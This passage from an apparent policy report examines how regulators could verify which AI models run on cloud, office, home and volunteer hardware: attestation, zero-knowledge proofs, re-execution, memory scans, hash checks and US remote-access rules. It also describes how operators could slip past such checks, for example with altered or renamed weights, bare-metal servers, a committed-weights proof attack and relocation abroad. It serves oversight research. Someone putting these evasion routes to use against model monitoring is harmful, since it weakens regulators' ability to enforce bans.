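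Attestation also depends on trusting whoever made the chip. A US regulator might accept NVIDIA's signature for data centres in the United States, but China would have little reason to accept it as proof of American compliance. Cankaya points out that researchers have built hidden flaws into a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. According to Kimpson and colleagues, firmware that could attest to a chip's activity doesn't exist yet.

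Attesting one server also doesn't show what an unattested server beside it is running. A verifier could rule out a second model only if every GPU in the building attested or was verifiably idle.

### Proving inference mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof could replace trusted hardware. The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that binds the operator to them without revealing them. For a sampled request, the operator computes a proof that those weights turn the input into the output. The verifier can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the weights.

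Producing the proof is the slow part. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports almost 15 minutes for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. A leading system for whole answers handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute on one machine. The newest system, *Sable* (2026), needs 92 seconds for an input of about 4,000 tokens to a 64-layer model, after a one-time setup of about 24 minutes. It has no zero-knowledge mode yet, so it can't protect an operator's secrets.

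An audit can use such proofs to check a finished answer in a single pass through the model, which would take minutes. Karvonen and colleagues considered the proofs impractical, citing an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, but that estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. Auditors can reduce the computation further by checking a random sample of answers. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion weights. If all of them were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the logged requests were false. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same number of proofs.

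The proofs have other weaknesses. They normally use whole-number arithmetic, so their results differ slightly from a GPU's. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that a provider can commit to weights that look like a large model's but do only a small model's work. This matters less for a whitelist if the regulator has tested the same committed weights, because the proof then refers to the model that the regulator approved. Like re-execution, a proof covers only the requests that the operator discloses.

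| Method | A different model replaces the declared one | A fine-tuned copy replaces it | A second model runs off the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Untested, but possible if the shapes differ | Unlikely to catch it | Untested |
| Re-execution with tolerance | Should catch it | Probably catches it with enough text, but untested | Misses it |
| Exact re-execution | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it, unless it alters a logged batch |
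| Network taps | Need re-execution as well | Need re-execution as well | Restrict the results that can leave |
| Attestation | Catches it if the report covers the weights | Catches it if the report covers the weights | Misses it, unless every chip attests |
| Proof of inference | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it |

### The burden on research and unregistered models

A company that serves a few models to the public could probably comply with a duty to declare everything. Its software is fairly stable, and it already handles every request. Storage wouldn't cost much. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers, handles about 2 trillion tokens a day, according to figures Cankaya cites. At four bytes per token, that is 8 terabytes a day. Privacy would be a bigger problem, because the company would have to keep conversations it might otherwise delete, and thieves could target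 them even if inspectors never read them.

Research would be much harder to fit into such a system. Researchers change their models and code all the time, so a signature check would encounter unfamiliar work almost constantly. To allow exact re-execution, they would have to keep every version of their software and avoid some fast GPU operations.

The sample rules in Cankaya's system overview would also require developers to commit to every checkpoint, an intermediate version saved during training. A lab that saved a 140 GB checkpoint every hour for a month would submit only 720 short hashes, but it would have to store about 100 terabytes of checkpoints to answer questions about them later. Requiring approval before any use, even inside the lab, would be a bigger obstacle. Researchers have to run a new model to find out whether an experiment worked, and anyone testing it for approval has to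 run it too. The rules would therefore need an exception for testing, perhaps with limits on computing power and access to tools, which would give violators a reason to describe forbidden work as a test.

Under a whitelist, the authorities also no longer have to prove that someone ran a banned model, as they do under a blacklist. Running any unregistered model is a violation, even if it is a student's harmless fine-tuned copy. Most of the violations a verifier found might be harmless, leaving fewer inspectors for the dangerous ones.

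If registration were automatic, a student could submit a model's hash and start work at once. But someone could also register a slightly altered banned model, because its hash would not match any on file. The regulator would therefore have to examine at least some of the registered models, and would still need a way to recognise a banned model after someone has changed it.

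## Reach beyond the large cloud providers

A duty to declare every model works only on computers that somebody can inspect. The computers that are easiest to inspect belong to a few large companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These shares are approximate because Epoch AI infers ownership from company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates.

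Cloud monitoring would cover less than 71%, because these companies use many of the chips themselves. Meta, for example, mostly runs its own work on its chips. When the company is also the operator, an outside inspector has to check it. The estimate also leaves out the gaming cards, laptops and phones that can run smaller models.

### Smaller clouds and resellers

After the five giants, the most important owners are probably the neoclouds. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also lists Nebius, Nscale and Lambda as major neoclouds and counts at least dozens more. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, so CoreWeave's capacity could supply about 600,000 H100s at 700 watts each. A regulator could deal with a company of that size much as it would with Microsoft. The dozens of small neoclouds are harder to deal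 with because each would need its own detector and someone to review the alarms.

A neocloud owns its hardware, so it can meter power and network traffic like any large provider. But many neoclouds rent out whole servers without a hypervisor, an arrangement called bare metal. A memory scan like Google's needs a hypervisor, so it can't run on these servers, and any telemetry comes through software that the tenant controls. Power measurements still work, mainly for detecting hidden training.

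Resellers add another gap because they rent servers in bulk and sublet them. The hardware owner sees one large customer whose workload combines those of many. The owner can install a meter, but only the reseller knows the final customers, and it may have no access to the hardware. On marketplaces such as Vast.ai, the owner may be a hobbyist with a few gaming cards. Acting on an alarm requires both the meter readings and the customers' identities, so a monitoring rule would have to make the owner and the reseller share them.

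Chip makers have some power over these companies. NVIDIA now demands a list of each neocloud's customers and their capacity needs before it allocates any chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). It has also told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). NVIDIA could add a workload monitor to its conditions. But its power comes partly from the shortage of chips, and a neocloud that could easily buy elsewhere would have less reason to accept.

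### A company's own machines

A business that runs a model in its own data centre controls the hardware and all the software. No cloud provider monitors it, and Google's memory scanner doesn't cover its machines. Detection there depends on what the law lets an inspector install.

In a large building, an inspector could use the methods designed for treaties: power meters, network taps and repeat runs of declared work. If a company rents space for its servers, the landlord already meters its electricity. Such a meter might reveal a large training run, but not which model is doing inference.

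An office server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at most, not much more than a home electric car charger, so the electricity company has no reason to notice it. It can still run a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Inspecting every office that might have one would be out of proportion to most bans, so the remaining options are checks in the driver or firmware and sales records showing who bought the server.

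Some self-hosted servers are visible from the internet. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that a 293-day scan had found about 175,000 publicly reachable machines in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. Ollama shows its installed models to anyone who can connect to it, so a regulator could search for a banned model by name without entering a building. This is one of the few methods that finds banned inference on private machines at almost no cost.

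This method finds only installations that owners have carelessly left open to outside connections. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the 175,000 installations found this way are exceptions, and the total number of private installations must be larger. Owners can also rename the models.

### What fits on a gaming card

Personal computers can run surprisingly large models if the weights are compressed. A model with 30 billion weights, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up:

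30 billion × 0.5 bytes = 15 GB

Real 4-bit formats also store scaling factors, which brings the total closer to 17 GB. On a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, that leaves about 7 GB for the context and other working data. Llama 3.3, a larger model, needs about 0.33 MB per token of context. Even at that rate, 7 GB would hold about 21,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long report.

Speed isn't much of an obstacle either. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a 24 GB card, reads about 1,000 GB per second from memory. With 15 GB of weights, it could produce up to 67 tokens per second, which is faster than anyone reads. The card draws at most about 450 watts, less than a small electric heater.

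The largest open-weight models need far more memory.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mid-sized open model | 30 billion | 15 GB | One 24 GB gaming card |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 35 GB | Two gaming cards, or one H100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 15 gaming cards, or five H100s |
| Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot | About 1 trillion | 500 GB | 22 gaming cards, or seven H100s |

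These figures cover the weights and only a little working memory. At 8 bits, DeepSeek-V3 wouldn't fit on a server with eight H100s, which have 640 GB between them. But even the largest models can run outside data centres. In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer, for about $10,000, with 512 GB of memory that its graphics processor can use. It can hold DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits and run it at a usable speed, since the model uses only 37 billion weights per token.

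How much this matters depends on how capable the models are. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one top gaming card trailed the best models by 6 to 12 months, based on benchmarks that may overstate small models' abilities. If that estimate still roughly holds, a home computer in December 2026 can run a model about as capable as the best models were around the start of the year.

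Consumer hardware undermines bans on models with public weights, but not every banned model can be run at home. If a company has kept the weights secret, a violator has to steal them or train a similar model first.

On a personal computer, the makers of the operating system, GPU driver and security software could install a detector. Comparing hashes of the weights is the most practical check because it doesn't require knowing what's in the user's conversations. Like any exact match, it misses altered copies, and owners could avoid it by installing another operating system, much as miners got around NVIDIA's limiter.

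Phones have less memory but are easier to control. A phone that can spare 4 GB can hold about 8 billion weights at 4 bits each. iPhones normally run only software that Apple has approved, so Apple could require apps to check their models against a list. Apple proposed a similar check in 2021, when it announced that iPhones would compare photos with hashes of known child-abuse images before uploading them. It postponed the plan within weeks after privacy groups objected, and abandoned it the following year. A search for AI models would probably meet at least as much resistance, with less public agreement about the harm.

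### One model on many volunteers' machines

People who can't fit a model on one computer can share the work. Petals, an open-source system released in 2022, splits a language model's layers among volunteers' machines. Each machine runs its own layers and sends the result over the internet to the next one.

Eight volunteers could run Llama 3.3, which has 80 layers of width 8,192, by holding ten layers each. At 4 bits, ten layers take up about 4.4 GB, which fits on a cheap gaming card. For every token, each machine passes on 8,192 numbers, about 16 KB at 16 bits. If every transfer takes 25 milliseconds, eight of them take a fifth of a second, so the group produces at most five tokens per second. Petals' developers report up to six for a model of this size, which is slow but good enough for a chatbot.

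Long inputs are a bigger problem. A 5,000-token instruction produces about 82 MB of data at each step between machines. Sending that takes over half a minute on a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. Agents that read long documents or large amounts of code would often have to wait for these transfers, so splitting a model this way is more useful for private conversation than for running many agents.

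Each volunteer has only part of the model, but a memory search could still detect that part. Ten layers at 4 bits fill about a million 4 KB pages, and matching a few of them would be enough. However, it would be hard to get permission to search eight people's homes. Power readings are even less useful, because each card works in short bursts and waits for the others.

A verifier can still find out what a public network is running by joining it, because newcomers must be able to see which machines hold which layers. This could detect banned inference without access to anyone's hardware, but it fails if the participants admit only people they know.

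Training over the internet is possible but harder, because the machines have to exchange far more data. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, this took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to require approval and monitoring under the draft treaty. But the machines were servers with eight H100s each, so a regulator that monitored small clouds could have found them.

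| Where the model runs | Who controls the machine | Who could install a detector | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | Provider controls the hardware, tenant the software | Provider | Telemetry and power for training; memory searches or attestation for a banned model, if the provider adds them |
| Small cloud or reseller | Hardware owner, with a reseller sometimes in between | Hardware owner, or the chip maker as a condition of sale | Power for training; attestation for a banned model; no hypervisor scans on bare metal |
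| Company data centre | The company | Inspector, or the landlord for power | Power for training; repeat runs and network taps for undeclared models |
| Office server | The company | Chip maker or software supplier | Driver and firmware checks; internet scans for open servers |
| Personal computer | Its owner | Maker of the operating system or driver | Hash checks against careless users |
| Phone | Its owner, within the maker's limits | Phone maker | Hash checks that are harder to remove |
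| Volunteers' network | Each volunteer | The same companies as for personal computers | Joining the network, if it is open |

### What the law asks of cloud companies

American law on cloud access has focused on who the customer is and where the chips are. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. The department confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

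Congress has tried to close this gap with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, which would bring remote access under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bill's official summary, which appears in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection. The bill would let the department regulate such access as it regulates exports. Providers' obligations would depend on the rules the department wrote.

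The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It was still in committee in June. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office. The House bill's best chance now may be the annual defence bill. Faisal reported on 4 December that leaders plan to attach several bills to the defence bill, including the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, and that the latter includes wording on remote access that McCormick supports. Neither the AI Overwatch Act nor the Remote Access Security Act was law at that point.

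The Commerce Department introduced a new rule without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Chip suppliers and data centres have to investigate their customers, including who owns them indirectly. Data centres already providing that much computing to such customers have until February 2027 to get a licence.

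Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 at 16 bits has 989 × 16, or about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, with linked data centres counted as one.

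This limit is high for enforcing a ban on models. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s could reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in under six weeks. They could also run hundreds of copies of a 70-billion-weight model, which needs two H100s at 16 bits. The rule was written to limit Chinese companies' access to computing, and it does not restrict an American or French customer running the same model on the same machines.

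Only the rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, depends on what the chips are doing. A provider that relies on this exemption needs some way to check that its customer is running such a system. Existing telemetry and power classifiers would need new training data to do this.

The department proposed broader identity checks in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud companies, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and contact information. It would also have required them to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal two years later. The reporting requirement, the only part about workloads, was based on the executive order that President Trump rescinded in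 2025.

Other measures follow the same pattern. The department's January 2026 terms for selling certain chips to China, published in the Federal Register, require the buyer to screen its customers so that unauthorised users can't access the chips remotely. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June, would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the department. Reporting would be voluntary, as the news agency IANS explains in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would give providers a useful way to report misuse they had already detected, but it wouldn't require them to look for it.

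Identity checks show who is renting chips, but not what is running on them. A provider can confirm that a customer is a real hospital in Lyon and still not know that someone there is running a banned model. The checks become useful once another method has flagged a possible violation, because the provider knows whom to ask, and anyone it cuts off will find it harder to return under another name.

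### Providers outside an agreement

Strict domestic rules don't bind a cloud company in a country that has refused to join an agreement, and anyone with an internet connection can still use a model hosted there. A question and its answer take a few kilobytes of encrypted traffic, which looks much like other web traffic. A government can block the addresses of well-known services, as some already do with foreign websites, but a private server with a handful of users would be much harder to find.

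Nearly every detector in the previous sections needs the cooperation of the company or country that has the chips. Without it, governments have to rely on trade restrictions. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies there. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions or a worse status under export law for countries that tolerate evasion. Martin reports that NVIDIA plans to apply the remote-access rule to GPU servers worldwide, in addition to requiring its monitoring service at neoclouds outside the United States.

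Projects that governments support for national reasons made up about 15% of NVIDIA's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI thinks companies own most of the chips involved. Those companies may need American chips, foreign loans or customers in member countries, and a government could make access to any of these conditional on monitoring.

Trade pressure works much less well on a country that makes its own chips, as China does through Huawei. NVIDIA's conditions of sale don't apply to Huawei's chips, and smuggled NVIDIA chips escape them too. Faisal reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China. If China stayed outside an agreement, the members could slow the growth of computing there but would have little way of knowing which models China ran.

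### Would violators simply move?

Critics of cloud monitoring can argue that it would drive prohibited work onto machines that nobody watches. This would be worse than the work staying in the cloud, where the provider at least keeps billing records and can cut off a customer. Supporters can reply that a ban doesn't have to reach every machine if the danger comes mainly from large deployments.

There is good evidence that people move restricted computing. When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, Chinese companies rented them in other countries, and smugglers brought others into China. The evidence is even clearer for cryptocurrency mining, which China banned in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that the country's share of Bitcoin mining fell to zero that July but was back to about a fifth of the world total by September. The researchers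 thought that many miners had kept working in secret and hidden their location until the ban had settled in. Other miners moved abroad, mostly to the United States and Kazakhstan.

A finished AI model is easier to move than a mining farm. Copying 140 GB over a fast office connection (one gigabit per second) takes about 19 minutes, and the model can then run on any machine with enough memory. A large training run is harder to move because it needs thousands of linked chips for weeks. Displacement is therefore a much stronger objection to a ban on running existing models than to a ban on training new ones. But miners were moving a business that made money every day, and nobody has measured how many users of a banned model would leave a monitored cloud.

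The argument about scale is convincing for some dangers. Suppose a government fears a hundred thousand AI agents doing research at once. At 50 tokens per second each, they would produce 5 million tokens per second. An H100 running a 70-billion-weight model at 40% of its rated speed produces about 2,800, so the agents would need about 1,800 H100s, and probably several times that at the speeds real services reach. A cluster of 1,800 draws over two megawatts and exceeds both the limit in the November rule and the 16 H100s that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. Scale also seems valuable to the leading developers, since Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their computing power faster than the world total has grown, according to Epoch AI.

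But the same research finds that most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading developers. A violator that needed 1,800 H100s could look for spare capacity among many smaller owners instead of building a data centre, and Epoch AI can't identify all of those owners.

Other dangers don't require a large deployment. One gaming card producing 67 tokens per second could write about 29,000 fraudulent emails of 200 tokens each in a day. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only a few good answers, which a single office server could provide just as well as a data centre. If those are the reasons for a ban, catching only large deployments would leave much of the danger in place.

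A limit based on the number of chips also makes sense only if a dangerous amount of work needs many of them, but each new generation of small models does more with the same card. If home computers stay 6 to 12 months behind the best models, a regulator that sets its limit by today's models will have to lower it repeatedly, and each reduction will subject more offices and homes to the rules.
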